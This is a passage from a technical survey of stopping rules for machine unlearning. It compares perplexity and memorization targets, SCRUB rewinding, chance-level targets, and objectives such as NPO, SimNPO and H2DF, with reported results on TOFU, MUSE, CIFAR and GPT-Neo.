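Loss and perplexity also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a negative natural logarithm of 200. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's divides it into 125, the first model has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the result would still vary with the text and the model's ability.

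### What the average hides

A model can reach the target perplexity on the forget set and still predict that text more accurately than new text. After gradient ascent on the code files, forget-set perplexity was 3.53, slightly past the target of 3.42. The model still predicted 78.2% of the tokens correctly, compared with 80.7% before unlearning and 72.9% on new code. Accuracy had fallen only about a third of the way to that last level.

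Gradient ascent had presumably made some tokens very unlikely while leaving many of the model's correct predictions in place. For example, a model that gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.37 has an average loss of 1.0, and so does a model that gives three of them a probability of 0.9 and the last one 0.025. Someone trying to recover the passage would learn much more from the second model.

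Membership tests can detect differences that average loss does not show. Two of the methods applied to the books finished with almost the same perplexity, 10.27 and 10.35, but the AUC of a membership test fell from 0.74 to 0.56 for one and only to 0.70 for the other. The test uses only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, so it can separate two sets of text with the same average loss. Loss is also averaged across documents, so a forget set could reach its target with half of the books over-forgotten and the other half untouched.

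### High loss and gibberish

A model that has lost its general abilities will also have high perplexity on the forget set. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Go Beyond Your Means* when they unlearned individual speakers from Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recognition model. They measured the word error rate, the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly, capped at 100%. In tests of their method, OrthoGrad, they stopped unlearning once the error rate on the chosen speaker's training recordings reached 75%, or after thirty epochs.

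A limit of 75% doesn't approximate retraining. The original model had an error of 11.1% on those recordings and 10.1% on recordings of the same speaker that it had never heard, so a retrained model would probably transcribe the speaker quite well. The limit makes sense if someone wants the system to fail on their voice, but the system can then fail on every other voice too. SCRUB raised the error to 100% for both the speaker and everyone else. OrthoGrad raised it to 96.2% for the speaker and only from 11.1% to 14.0% for other people.

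One variant of OrthoGrad failed in the opposite way. It finished with an average error of 96.7% on the recordings used for unlearning but only 64.3% on new recordings of the same people, with large differences between speakers. Both this variant and SCRUB would have passed a limit based on the forget set alone.

The same kind of false success occurs in language models. In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) tested gradient ascent with an output penalty on TOFU, scoring forgetting and general ability from 0 to 1. When the method removed 1% of the data, it scored 0.62 for forgetting and 0.71 for ability. When it removed 10%, the forgetting score rose to 0.94 but the ability score fell to zero, so a developer who checked only forgetting would have preferred the second model.

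The table below shows the membership results from Chen and colleagues, which are more surprising. The ideal membership score is 0.5. The output-penalty method again combines gradient ascent with a penalty on changes to the retain-set outputs. The two versions of their own method are HAMU-Q, which sets a minimum rise in forget-set loss for each update, and HAMU-U, which sets a minimum improvement on the retain set.

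| Method | Rise in forget-set loss | Ability score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| HAMU-Q | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.552 |
| HAMU-U | 4.4 | 0.79 | 0.198 |
| Output penalty | 7.1 | 0.34 | 0.098 |
| Gradient difference | 11.3 | 0.19 | 0.186 |
| SCRUB | 13.2 | 0.58 | 0.216 |
| Gradient ascent | 105.6 | 0.00 | 0.447 |

The membership score is close to 0.5 after a rise of 2.1 and again after a rise of 105.6. In between, over-forgetting makes the forget set stand out. The second value probably occurs because gradient ascent had damaged the model so severely that it predicted all text about equally badly. The table compares different methods, so it doesn't track a single run, but it shows why a floor on forget-set loss also needs an upper limit and why a good membership score can't replace a check on ability.

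Requiring both a minimum of forgetting and a minimum of ability would exclude the collapsed models but not every failure, because the result depends on how the developer tests ability. When Jeung and colleagues asked one question at a time, one method scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.70 for ability on the largest TOFU forget set. They then put a forgotten question and a retained one into the same prompt and measured how much better the model answered the retained one. The method scored 0.04 on this test, where 1 is perfect separation.

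### Between one check and the next

Shamsian and colleagues call their 75% limit "somewhat arbitrary" but argue that its exact value matters little, because the error rate stayed low for much of the run and then jumped, usually past any reasonable limit in a single step. Their results support this, since the average final error for the five variants of OrthoGrad was between 92% and 100%. A limit of 60% or 85% would probably have selected much the same models.

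The jump doesn't make stopping easier, because how far the run overshoots depends on how often the developer checks the loss. In the two-token example of gradient ascent, the loss rises by nearly 0.2 per step once the model has forgotten the token. A developer who checks every five steps will overshoot a loss limit by at most about 1, which multiplies the perplexity by 2.7. If the developer checks every fifty steps, the overshoot can approach 10, which multiplies the perplexity by about 20,000.

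Checking the loss on each batch would reduce the delay with little extra computation, but a single batch may not represent the whole forget set. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate, but it lags behind the model's current loss, which matters most when the loss is rising fastest. A smaller learning rate near the limit would help with both problems. Test scores are harder to check this often because the model has to generate text or transcribe speech each time.

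Some runs never reach the limit. Shamsian and colleagues removed whole classes from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, aiming to stop once accuracy on the removed class fell below 1%. When they combined gradient ascent with training on retained images, that accuracy still averaged 28.9% after the last permitted epoch and varied widely between classes. They reported the model from that epoch, so the preset maximum number of epochs determined when unlearning stopped.

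## Stopping when forgotten data look like unseen data

The perplexity targets for papers, code and books came from new text of the same kind, and the same idea works for other measures of performance. A developer doesn't have the retrained model but can often find records that the existing model has never seen. If the forgotten and unseen records come from the same source, and only chance decided which went into training, a model trained on neither should do about equally well on both. The developer can therefore measure the existing model's performance on the unseen records and stop unlearning once performance on the forget set has dropped to that level.

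A model can predict some text well without having trained on it, so this target requires the forget set to become only as hard to predict as similar unseen text. The match holds for averages over similar groups, so it can fail if the groups differ or if a few records behave unlike the rest.

### Two measures of memorised text

Jang and colleagues turned the idea into a stopping rule for language models in 2022. Their rule combines extraction likelihood, the measure they used in their test of eight kinds of text, with a simpler one called memorization accuracy. For a passage of T tokens, extraction likelihood is

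ELₙ = 1/(T − n) × the sum, for t from 1 to T − n, of OVERLAPₙ(model's continuation from position t, true text from position t).

OVERLAPₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the true text. Jang and colleagues set n to 10 and had the model write each continuation greedily, always taking the most probable next token. If the model writes 50 tokens and only the first 20 match the true text, 11 of the continuation's 41 ten-token sequences match, so the overlap is 0.27.

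Memorization accuracy is

MA is the fraction of positions from 1 to T − 1 where the model's most probable token is the true one.

This measure uses teacher forcing, so a wrong guess at one position doesn't affect the next. For extraction likelihood, the model continues from its own output, and one early mistake can make the rest diverge from the original text. Extraction likelihood should therefore fall sooner during unlearning.

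Jang and colleagues set the targets using 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each from the validation part of the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection on which GPT-Neo was trained. The texts had the same mix of domains as the training part. The targets are the original model's averages on both measures over these texts. Unlearning stops when each of the forget set's averages is at or below its target.

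| GPT-Neo model | Extraction likelihood target | Memorization accuracy target |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 4.99% | 29.94% |
| 1.3 billion | 5.68% | 33.27% |
| 2.7 billion | 5.53% | 34.02% |

The models correctly predict about a third of the tokens in text they have never seen, so a target of zero accuracy would require far more than forgetting. Each model needs its own targets, and calculating them takes a fair amount of compute. Measuring extraction likelihood on the whole validation sample requires generating 1.9 million continuations, although the developer only has to do this once per model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the targets depend on which unseen texts they chose.

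### The price of reaching the targets

Jang and colleagues tested the rule by removing 32 passages at once, with five different samples of passages for each model. They also tried a looser stopping point, ending unlearning once GPT-Neo protected the passages better than an OPT model of the same size did. OPT, another family of openly released models, was trained on data from which repeated text had been removed, and it had memorised less of the passages.

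The table gives averages over the five draws. The benchmark column is average accuracy on nine language tasks. The dialogue column is an average F1 score from 0 to 100, which measures how much the words in the model's replies overlap with those in reference replies.

| Model and stopping point | Epochs | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Benchmarks | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
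| 125M, original | – | 30.9% | 77.4% | 43.4% | 9.4 |
| 125M, OPT level | 11.0 | 3.7% | 50.1% | 42.6% | 8.0 |
| 125M, unseen-text level | 17.2 | 1.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% | 2.6 |
| 1.3B, original | – | 67.6% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 11.5 |
| 1.3B, OPT level | 8.0 | 11.0% | 62.2% | 49.7% | 11.6 |
| 1.3B, unseen-text level | 13.8 | 1.9% | 30.4% | 49.7% | 8.5 |
| 2.7B, original | – | 70.4% | 93.4% | 52.3% | 11.5 |
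| 2.7B, OPT level | 5.4 | 13.0% | 66.0% | 52.3% | 12.5 |
| 2.7B, unseen-text level | 10.8 | 1.6% | 31.0% | 51.9% | 11.1 |

The largest model reached the unseen-text level with little damage. The smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, and its dialogue score fell to 0.0 in one of its five runs. The middle model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed, but its dialogue score fell by about a quarter, so the measured damage depends on which ability test is used.

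Perplexity on a sample of the Pile's validation text also rose, from 17.8 to 577.6 for the smallest model and from 10.4 to 17.9 for the largest. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary, mostly without changing which token is most probable, which would raise perplexity while leaving benchmark accuracy intact. That may explain the larger models' results, but it fits the smallest one poorly, since that model also did much worse at dialogue.

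### Which condition ends the run

Memorization accuracy seems to have determined when most of these runs ended. When the smallest model reached the OPT level, after 11.0 epochs on average, its extraction likelihood was 3.7%, already below the target of 4.99%, but its memorization accuracy was still 50.1%, about 20 points above target. Reaching the memorization accuracy target took about six more epochs, during which most of the damage occurred. By the end, extraction likelihood had fallen to 1.0%, a fifth of its target.

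The two larger models finished with extraction likelihoods about a third of their targets, but memorization accuracies only about three points below target. Jang and colleagues also varied the length of the sequences in the extraction measure for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The extraction target ranged from 7.85% for five-token sequences to 2.66% for forty-token ones, yet average benchmark accuracy after unlearning stayed between 49.85% and 49.93%, as would be expected if the memorization accuracy target determined when unlearning stopped.

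A developer who cared only about verbatim extraction could therefore have stopped unlearning much earlier on the smallest model and kept most of its dialogue ability. But the stricter condition is justified, because a model that still predicts half the tokens of a passage, compared with 30% for unseen text, retains information about the passage even if it can no longer reproduce it verbatim.

Neither condition has a lower limit, so a ruined model can satisfy both. In one run, Jang and colleagues removed 128 passages at once from the largest model. The final model had a memorization accuracy of 16.5%, less than half the target, and an extraction likelihood of 3.8%. The run succeeded under the rule, even though the model's average benchmark accuracy had dropped from 52.3% to 34.8% and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 62.2% to 0.4%. Memorization accuracy had fallen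 so far past its target that extraction likelihood may have been the last condition to hold, so it isn't safe to drop either measure.

The rule adjusts the length of the run to the learning rate, but the damage still depends on the rate, so two runs can stop at the same memorization accuracy and leave very different models. Over ten epochs on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Jang and colleagues found that lower rates preserved ability but didn't reach the targets, while higher rates made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially.

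### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Jang and colleagues fixed their targets before the run. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues introduced a rule that sets the target afterwards. They designed it for their own method, SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original outputs on the forget set.

SCRUB alternates between an epoch of updates on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, and may finish with extra epochs on the retain set to repair damage. It aims for the highest forget error it can reach without harming the rest. This suits a developer who wants to remove a harmful bias, because the model should then never give the old answer. For privacy it can go too far, so Kurmanji and colleagues added a step called rewinding:

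1. Build a validation set of unseen examples with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only pictures of one class, the validation set does too.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation set.
4. Release the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten roughly as much as it can. If it still classifies unseen pictures of the class correctly, it must be relying on what it learned from the retain set, and a retrained model could do the same.

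Kurmanji and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing 100 pictures of one class from a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They then trained a simple attacker to tell the losses of forgotten pictures from those of unseen pictures in the same class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Error on forgotten pictures | Error on test pictures | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
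| Original | 0.0% | 17.4% | 65.3% |
| Retrained | 29.3% | 17.4% | 54.0% |
| SCRUB, end of run | 71.7% | 17.0% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB, after rewinding | 19.3% | 17.5% | 58.7% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten pictures easier to identify than they had been before any unlearning. Its test error was slightly lower than the original model's, so checking test error would not have revealed the problem. Rewinding removed most of the excess and brought attack accuracy within five points of the retrained model's.

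However, the 19.3% average had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over three runs, compared with 2.5 for the retrained model, so some rewound models must have ended well away from 29.3%. SCRUB ran for only five rounds in this experiment, so it may not have produced a checkpoint close to the target.

Results for a second classifier, All-CNN, look better. Rewinding lowered the forget error from 33.0% to 26.3%, compared with 26.7% after retraining, and lowered attack accuracy from 51.0% to 49.3%. But the ResNet result is more dependable, because Kurmanji and colleagues also report that rewinding took effect only in the ResNet experiment, and their summary gives different attack figures for All-CNN.

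Very small forget sets make the target harder to reach. Kurmanji and colleagues removed ten pictures from a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over ten runs. Rewinding reduced the forget error only from 45% to 40%, while the retrained model's error was 19%. With twenty pictures, rewinding reduced it from 29% to 23%, compared with 19.5% for the retrained model. In a forget set of ten, each picture accounts for ten percentage points of error, so a close match isn't always possible.

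Rewinding also can't help if the run ends too early. Kurmanji and colleagues tune SCRUB to protect accuracy on retained and validation data, and they acknowledge that this can end the run before the forget error is high enough. Earlier checkpoints will then usually be further from the target, so the developer has to train for longer or change the settings.

They also tested SCRUB against a much stronger attack, which required 256 additional models and thousands of unlearning runs on each. To save computation, they replaced rewinding with a filter that kept only the runs whose forget error ended within 0.1 of the validation error. SCRUB resisted this attack better than the other methods they tried. The result supports matching the two errors, but it doesn't show that rewinding works as well as filtering.

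### A reference from a damaged model

Rewinding uses the validation error of the last checkpoint as its target, and unlearning has changed that checkpoint the most. The unseen pictures in the validation set resemble the forgotten ones, so pushing the model away from its original answers on the forget set may also make it less accurate on the validation set. The target would then be higher than a retrained model's validation error, and rewinding would select a checkpoint that has forgotten too much.

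Suppose a retrained model would get 30% of the unseen pictures wrong, but the final SCRUB model gets 50% wrong. The developer then rewinds to an earlier checkpoint with a forget error of 50%, where the model may be less damaged and get only 30% of unseen pictures wrong. The released model would do noticeably worse on forgotten pictures than on similar unseen ones, which is the difference an attacker looks for.

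Kurmanji and colleagues don't report the validation errors they used as targets, so we can only judge the risk indirectly. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a 20-point rise in one class's error would have raised overall test error by two points if the other classes had stayed the same. In the ResNet experiment, overall test error fell slightly, from 17.4% to 17.0%. The rewound models also had a lower forget error than the retrained ones on average, whereas an inflated target would tend to push it higher, so serious distortion seems unlikely in that experiment.

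The CIFAR-100 experiment with ten pictures was less reassuring, because the rewound model's forget error was 40%, about twice the retrained model's. An inflated target would produce such a gap, but a shortage of suitable checkpoints could too.

The risk should be greater with methods that do more damage to the model's overall performance. When Kurmanji and colleagues combined gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the ResNet's test error rose from 17.4% to 21.7% and its error on the retain set rose from zero to 3.9%. If plain gradient ascent were run until the model collapsed, the final model would also fail on the validation set, so the target forget error for rewinding would be close to that of guessing.

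Taking the reference from the original model, as Jang and colleagues did, avoids this problem but introduces another. The original model learned from the forget set, which helps it on similar unseen data. The effect should be negligible for 32 short passages out of 825 gigabytes of text, but it's very large if the forget set is an entire class. Kurmanji and colleagues removed every training picture of one CIFAR-10 class, and the retrained model got them all wrong because it had never seen the class. The original model would presumably recognise most unseen pictures of the class, so a target taken from it would stop unlearning far too soon. The final SCRUB model also got every forgotten picture wrong, and rewinding correctly kept that model.

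A developer could measure the reference error before and after unlearning. If the two values agree, neither problem is likely to be serious. If the later error is much higher, either the forget set supplied much of what the model knew about that kind of data or unlearning has damaged the model, and the two measurements can't show which.

### Guessing as a target

Another approach uses no unseen data and aims for the score that random guessing would give. Jang and colleagues note that earlier work on image classifiers mostly tried to reduce accuracy on a whole class to this level. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, used the same target in a small experiment with a language of three tokens. In the original data, one token followed each of the other two 90% of the time. To unlearn this pattern, they trained the model to give each token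 a probability of one third after either of those two. Its accuracy fell from 0.91 to about 0.33.

Chance is an appealing target for multiple-choice tests because the developer knows it in advance. With four options per question, guessing scores 0.25 on average, but the score on any particular test will vary. The standard error for n questions is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n),

which is 0.032 for 180 questions. A developer might therefore accept any score up to three standard errors above chance, or 0.25 + 3 × 0.032 ≈ 0.35. A model that really is guessing would exceed this limit only once or twice in a thousand tests.

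The limit is much worse at detecting a model that retains some of the knowledge. A model with a true accuracy of 0.33 would pass about 70% of the time. With 1,800 questions, the standard error falls to 0.010 and the same rule gives a limit of 0.28, which this model would almost always exceed. Any such limit should therefore depend on the number of questions.

It should also have a lower limit. If a model scores 0.10 on four-option questions, someone who rejects its answer each time and guesses among the other three would be right 30% of the time. If unlearning has made the correct answers the ones the model ranks last, someone who sees the probabilities could do better still by picking the last-ranked option. A limit three standard errors below chance would be about 0.15 for 180 questions.

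Chance-level accuracy on the forgotten data also doesn't show whether a model has kept its other abilities, since a collapsed model guesses too. A stopping rule with a chance-level target must therefore include a check on those abilities, such as accuracy on the retain set. In their tests on language models, Qian and colleagues considered only unlearned models whose accuracy on that set had dropped by at most 10%.

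### Why retraining doesn't lead to chance

A retrained model can score far above chance on the forget set, as it did with the celebrity photographs in the experiment by Golatkar and colleagues. GPT-Neo has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries. Its accuracy on unseen text was about 30% or more, because grammar, common phrases and the preceding words narrow the possibilities. In a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that rules out two implausible options and guesses between the other two scores 0.5 on average without knowing the fact in question.

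The score can also be below chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 pictures of a class, the retrained ResNet classified 70.7% of the forgotten pictures correctly, but when they removed the whole class, it classified none correctly. A target of 10% would have been too low in the first case and too high in the second.

Qian and colleagues give a simpler example, a classifier that separates clusters of points from a uniform background. They unlearned some clusters by training the classifier to label those points as background, and its accuracy on them fell from 1.00 to about 0.02. Accuracy near zero is right here, rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because a classifier that had never seen these clusters would have seen only background in those places.

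Chance-level accuracy is therefore a sensible target if the developer wants the model to be unable to answer, as with questions about making weapons. A developer who has promised to delete a customer's record needs to match the score of a model retrained without that record, and the score on unseen data is a much better estimate of this than chance.

### Equal accuracy and different confidence

A model can be as accurate on the forget set as on unseen data and still leave the forget set recognisable. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.60 are both right, but their losses are 0.01 and 0.51. A membership test can detect this difference even if every answer is correct.

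Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 photographs of one person from an All-CNN trained on celebrity faces. A model retrained without those photographs got only 0.3% of them wrong, and the original model and SCRUB got none wrong. A rule that compared these errors would have approved the original model before unlearning started. However, a membership inference attack separated forgotten photographs from unseen ones with an accuracy of 59.0% for the original model, 57.7% for SCRUB and 52.0% for the retrained model. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to about two points, so SCRUB probably differs from the retrained model but may not differ from the original.

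Memorization accuracy has the same weakness because it depends only on the most probable token. If the true token has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one has 0.46, the position counts as forgotten. Greedy decoding, which Jang and colleagues also used for extraction likelihood, always produces the wrong token there, but sampling from the model's probabilities produces the true token 45% of the time.

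### Training toward held-out predictions

The rules from 2022 and 2023 use unseen data only to decide when to stop, and they were tested on small language models and image classifiers. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses unseen data during training, pushing the model's predictions on the forget set toward its predictions on held-out examples. This method compares full probability distributions, so it can correct a model that gives the right answers with too much confidence.

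A fixed target also makes the exact stopping point less important, because the updates can shrink as the model approaches the target, as in Dolgova and Stich's method. SCRUB, by contrast, keeps training toward a higher forget error until the developer stops it.

The choice of target still matters. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on half of the unseen pictures in a class and 0.35 on the other half, for an average of 0.65. If a developer trains every forgotten picture toward 0.65, the forget set will have the right mean confidence but almost no variation, and an attacker could pick out the forgotten pictures because their confidences are so alike. Golatkar and colleagues saw a similar pattern after fine-tuning on random labels. Using predictions on individual unseen pictures as targets would preserve the variation, but the developer would have to choose a comparable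 unseen picture for each forgotten one.

Held-out examples used as training targets can't also provide an independent test. The model has learned to respond to the forgotten data as it does to those examples, so comparing the two will tend to make unlearning look more successful than a comparison with new data would. The developer needs a separate set of unseen records for the final check, which may be hard to find when the forget set is one person's messages or a single author's books.

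## Building the stopping point into the training objective

Most of the rules so far stop training from outside the objective, so they only work if someone checks the model at the right moment. With gradient ascent that moment is brief, because the push on a token is strongest after the model has forgotten it. If the objective stopped pushing at that point, a late check would do less harm. Training could also stop on each passage once it is forgotten and continue on the others, whereas an outside rule stops training on the whole forget set at the same step.

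*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) modifies gradient ascent by multiplying each token's term in the loss by pᵅ, where p is the model's current probability for the token and α is a positive setting. If we treat this weight as a constant when differentiating and set α to 0.5, the size of the gradient on the token's logit is √p × (1 − p). This is 0.01 at p = 0.99, peaks at 0.38 when p is one third, and falls to 0.03 at p = 0.001, compared with 0.999 for plain gradient ascent at that point. The paper describes the weight as "functioning as early stopping", and in its TOFU runs the weighted method did much less damage to other data relative to the forgetting it achieved. But the gradient shrinks at the same probabilities for every token, even though a retrained model would give some tokens a high probability and others almost none.

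### How NPO slows itself down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which MUSE tested alongside gradient ascent, applies a weight to whole answers instead of single tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted it from a form of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treat each forgotten answer as a rejected one and leave out the preferred one. The loss for one answer is

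loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π₀)^β),

where π is the probability the current model gives the whole answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. If we write u for log(π/π₀), the loss becomes (2/β) × log(1 + exp(βu)), and its derivative with respect to u is

weight = 2 exp(βu) / (1 + exp(βu)) = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

Since π₀ is fixed, the gradient of the NPO loss is this weight times the gradient of log π. Gradient ascent uses a constant weight of 1. NPO's weight also starts at 1, because the current and original models are initially the same, but it shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The NPO loss can't fall below zero, so further forgetting can only reduce it by a limited amount.

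As a rough approximation, suppose each step lowers u by an amount proportional to the weight. Under gradient ascent, u then falls by the same amount at every step. Under NPO, the weight is close to 2 exp(βu) once u is well below zero, so the total fall after t steps grows like log(t)/β. With β = 0.1, lowering the answer's log probability by another 10 takes about 1.7 times as many further steps as the run has already had. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the distance between the model's current and original weights grows in proportion to t under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof requires that the forgotten examples number no more than the features and overlap very little.

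Unlearning can slow down without stopping at the right place. The table shows the weight at β = 0.1 for two answers of different lengths as their average loss rises above its original value.

| Rise in average loss | Weight for a 20-token answer | Weight for a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |

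If a retrained model's loss were 0.5 higher than the original model's on both answers, NPO would still be pushing the short answer at half strength when the unlearned model reached that loss, and would have almost stopped pushing the long one well before then. NPO's weight depends on how far the answer's probability has moved from its value under the original model, and doesn't account for how a model that had never seen the answer would treat it.

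### NPO with and without retained text

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed 1% of the authors in the dataset, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. On the larger forget sets, its forget quality never reached 0.05. They describe the right stopping time for gradient ascent as "highly instance-dependent". Forget quality under NPO rose and then levelled off after several epochs, so a developer who stopped an epoch late would have lost little.

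On the 10% task, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed 0.05 and kept most of the model's ability. With more weight on the retain term, the same combination passed even when Zhang and colleagues removed 90% of the authors. But these results somewhat overstate how well every method works, because the main comparison shows each one at the epoch with its highest forget quality, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model.

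Without retain training, NPO can still collapse. In the MUSE experiments, it destroyed all the retained knowledge by the end of the first epoch. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) later ran NPO alone on both MUSE datasets in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, and it again scored zero for retained knowledge, as did gradient ascent. The run on the news articles took less than four minutes.

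Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Simplicity Prevails*. They measured NPO's weights on TOFU and found that most were close to 1 during the first epoch, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and can do much of its damage before the weights drop. On the MUSE news articles, an epoch is only about twelve updates, which leaves the weights little time to limit the damage.

The optimiser may also weaken the effect. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the weight shrinks for every forgotten answer at once, the average eventually shrinks too and restores part of the step size. Retain training would limit this, because its gradient doesn't shrink with the forget term. None of these experiments isolates the optimiser's role, so this remains a guess.

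Retain training seems to improve forgetting as well as repair damage. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, both forget quality and the model's ability improved. They suggest that retain training preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, which is how a retrained model would behave. Between 2 and 5, ability kept improving but forget quality declined.

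### Dropping the original model

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO's comparison with the original model is a flaw. An answer that the original model barely knew needs little unlearning, but NPO still pushes its probability down from where it started. They found that NPO matched the retrained model less well on the shorter half of the TOFU answers (forget quality 0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

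Their method, SimNPO, replaces log(π/π₀) with the answer's log probability divided by its number of tokens. That quantity is minus the average loss, which we can call ℓ, so the SimNPO loss is

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + exp(−βℓ)),

and its push on the average loss has strength 2 exp(−βℓ) / (1 + exp(−βℓ)). The length of the answer and the original model's opinion of it no longer matter. With β = 2, the push is 0.24 at a loss of 1 and 0.04 at a loss of 2.

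On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, at almost the same general ability. On the MUSE news articles, its privacy score was 72.9, compared with 108.9 for NPO. A score of 0 would match the retrained model, so 72.9 is still severe over-forgetting. SimNPO also retained slightly more knowledge than NPO, but its retained-knowledge score was 39.7, down from 54.3 before unlearning.

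The strength of SimNPO's push also doesn't depend on the model's loss on unseen text. At a loss of 2, the push is as strong for a passage of program code as for a passage from a novel, although models can predict code easily even when it is new. A developer could tune β for each kind of text, but would still need another way to determine where the push should fade.

### A band of losses from unseen text

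Before unlearning starts, *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) measures the original model's loss on unseen examples similar to each forgotten one and uses the results to set a lower target a and an upper target b. In the experiments on MUSE news articles, a was the median of those losses and b was the 90th percentile. During unlearning, the objective raises a forgotten example's loss if it is below a and lowers it if it is above b.

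The objective for one example with average loss s is

loss = h(a − s) + γ × h(s − b), where h(x) = τ log(1 + exp(x/τ)).

The function h is close to zero when x is well below zero and close to x when x is well above it, with τ controlling how smoothly it bends. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the net upward push on s is

push = σ((a − s)/τ) − γ × σ((s − b)/τ).

Yao illustrates the method with a memorised answer that has a loss of 0.4 and a target band of 1.4 to 2.2. The table shows the push for that band, calculated with the settings from the news experiments, τ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5.

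| Loss on the forgotten example | Net upward push |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 2.2 | −0.21 |
| 3.0 | −0.48 |

On its own, this example's loss would settle at about 1.9. That is a real stopping point, and neither NPO nor SimNPO has one.

But the many examples in a forget set all share the model's weights. Yao ran H2DF for fifty steps on the news articles and monitored a validation sample of 200 examples. The last ten steps changed the model considerably.

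| Validation sample | Step 40 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set loss | 1.530 | 1.800 |
| Forget-set perplexity | 4.62 | 6.05 |
| Retain-set loss | 1.598 | 1.852 |
| Retain-set perplexity | 4.94 | 6.37 |
| Forgotten examples below the band | 57.5% | 28.0% |
| Inside the band | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Above the band | 30.0% | 56.0% |

Perplexity rose by about 30% on both the forget and retain sets in those ten steps. The number of examples inside the band hardly changed, but many jumped from below the band to above it.

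Because the band runs from the median to the 90th percentile, roughly half of comparable unseen examples should fall below it, 40% inside and 10% above. At step 40 the share below was about right, but the forgotten articles were much too spread out, with three times the expected share above the band. Raising the loss on examples that still need forgetting also raises it on examples that have already finished. At these settings the restoring force can reach only half the strength of the upward push, so it can't fully offset this effect. It still helps, since without the upper target 47.0% of the examples were above the band at step 40 and 79.5% at step 50.

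Yao therefore still had to choose a checkpoint, and took the one where the share of validation examples below the band was closest to 50%. For three random seeds, this rule selected steps 40, 50 and 50. In the second run, 93% of the examples were still below their targets at step 50, and the forget-set loss was only 0.956, a perplexity of 2.60. Fifty steps were too many for one seed and far too few for another, with the same data and settings. Occasional training on retained articles reduced the damage, but left 90.5% of the forgotten examples below the band at the end of the run.

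The fixed band is also based on the loss that unseen articles had before unlearning, so it becomes outdated if that loss changes during the run. On the full evaluation data for the first seed, H2DF raised the average forget-set loss from 0.576 to 1.557 but lowered the AUC of a loss-based membership test only from 0.981 to 0.949. This is likely because loss also rose on other articles. It went from 0.761 to 1.666 on retained articles and presumably rose on unseen ones, so the forgotten articles matched only the earlier loss of unseen articles. Recalculating the band during the run would keep the comparison current, but if unlearning had damaged the model, the new targets would reflect that damage.

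Yao's choice of comparable examples could also set the target too low. Yao matches unseen examples to forgotten ones partly by the original model's loss, and a memorised article has an unusually low loss. Its closest matches would therefore be unseen articles that happen to be very easy for the model to predict. The effect may be modest, because the groups are coarse and the method drops matching criteria when a group becomes too small. In the TOFU experiments, Yao also required each answer's loss to rise by at least 0.5.

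H2DF was steadier on TOFU, where Yao ran it for 500 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and added a batch of retained data every tenth step. Over three seeds, the final forget-set loss was 1.528 with a standard deviation of 0.049, compared with 1.595 and 0.196 for gradient ascent. Gradient difference did about as well as H2DF, but it trained on retained data at every step. The test was fairly easy, however, because the original model had not memorised the answers very strongly, with a loss of about 1.0 on both the forget set and the retain set before unlearning.

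### Stopping when the correct token loses its lead

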